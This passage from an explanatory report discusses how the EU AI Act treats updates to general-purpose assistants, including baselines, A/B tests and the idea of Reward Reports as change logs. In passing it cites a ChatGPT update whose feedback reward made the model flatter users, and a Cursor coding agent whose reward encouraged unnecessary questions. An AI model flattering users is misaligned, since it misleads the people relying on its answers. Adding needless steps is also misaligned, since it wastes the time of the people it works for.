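A test of A alone would show only the improvement. To find the problem, the hospital could run the old and new versions of A on the same patients and compare the alarms and doses that follow. The FDA's appendix includes a question about devices whose outputs affect other equipment, but a manufacturer may not know which systems each hospital has connected to the product. Article 72 requires monitoring of these interactions where relevant. But CERRE finds it unclear how the four vendors and the hospital should share responsibility when the danger comes from the combination.

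### Why a general-purpose assistant has no baseline

The rules on substantial modification require comparing a changed system with the version that passed an assessment. A general-purpose assistant usually has no such version, because it can write a poem, fix a program or summarise a contract, and nobody has assessed it for one defined purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, but these don't create the same kind of baseline. An update like the one that made ChatGPT flatter its users would therefore not have required a new conformity assessment under the modification rules.

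A company that builds a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to get that tool assessed. But CERRE also describes an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant. Some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and a few ask it to compare candidates. Nobody decided to introduce a hiring system, and it isn't clear whether the employer has become the provider of one. This is even harder to settle if the assistant can plan and use other software, because it might start comparing candidates as one step in a larger task.

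It is also unclear how the AI Act applies to testing new versions on users. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Regulators could treat an A/B test of a new version inside an existing product as research or as the release of a modified system. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows real-world tests under conditions that include registration and the informed consent of participants. CERRE finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, whose developers routinely run A/B tests.

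### Reward Reports

A developer could still create a baseline voluntarily by recording what it wants an assistant to do and how that changes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a format for this. Earlier documents, such as model cards, mostly describe a model as it was at release, whereas the developer of a learning system would revise its Reward Report as the system changed.

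In a Reward Report, the developer explains what the system is optimising and why, which people and institutions it affects, how it works and how its effects will be measured. The developer also decides in advance what should prompt a revision, and keeps a log of changes. A predetermined change control plan sets out which changes a manufacturer may make, while a Reward Report also records the choices behind changes already made.

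Suppose OpenAI had kept one when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training. The entry could have recorded the new reward, the hope of more useful answers, and the risk that the reward would favour agreeable ones. It could also have named a test for flattery and a result that would stop the release. Staff who felt that the model's tone was off would then have had an agreed test to point to, though the entry itself wouldn't have detected the flattery.

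Gilbert and colleagues wrote example Reward Reports for BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot designed to improve through conversations and feedback, and for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The examples show that the format can describe very different systems, but they are not records that companies kept while running their products. No company appears to have published a Reward Report for a live assistant, and there seems to be no study of whether keeping one leads to better updates.

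The format would also need adjusting for fast update cycles. If a developer released a new version every five hours and wrote an entry for each, few people would read them. The developer could instead record versions automatically and write a full entry only when it changed the reward, the source of feedback or the judge. For example, the reward for Cursor's coding agent had encouraged unnecessary questions, and the change to that reward would have deserved a full entry.
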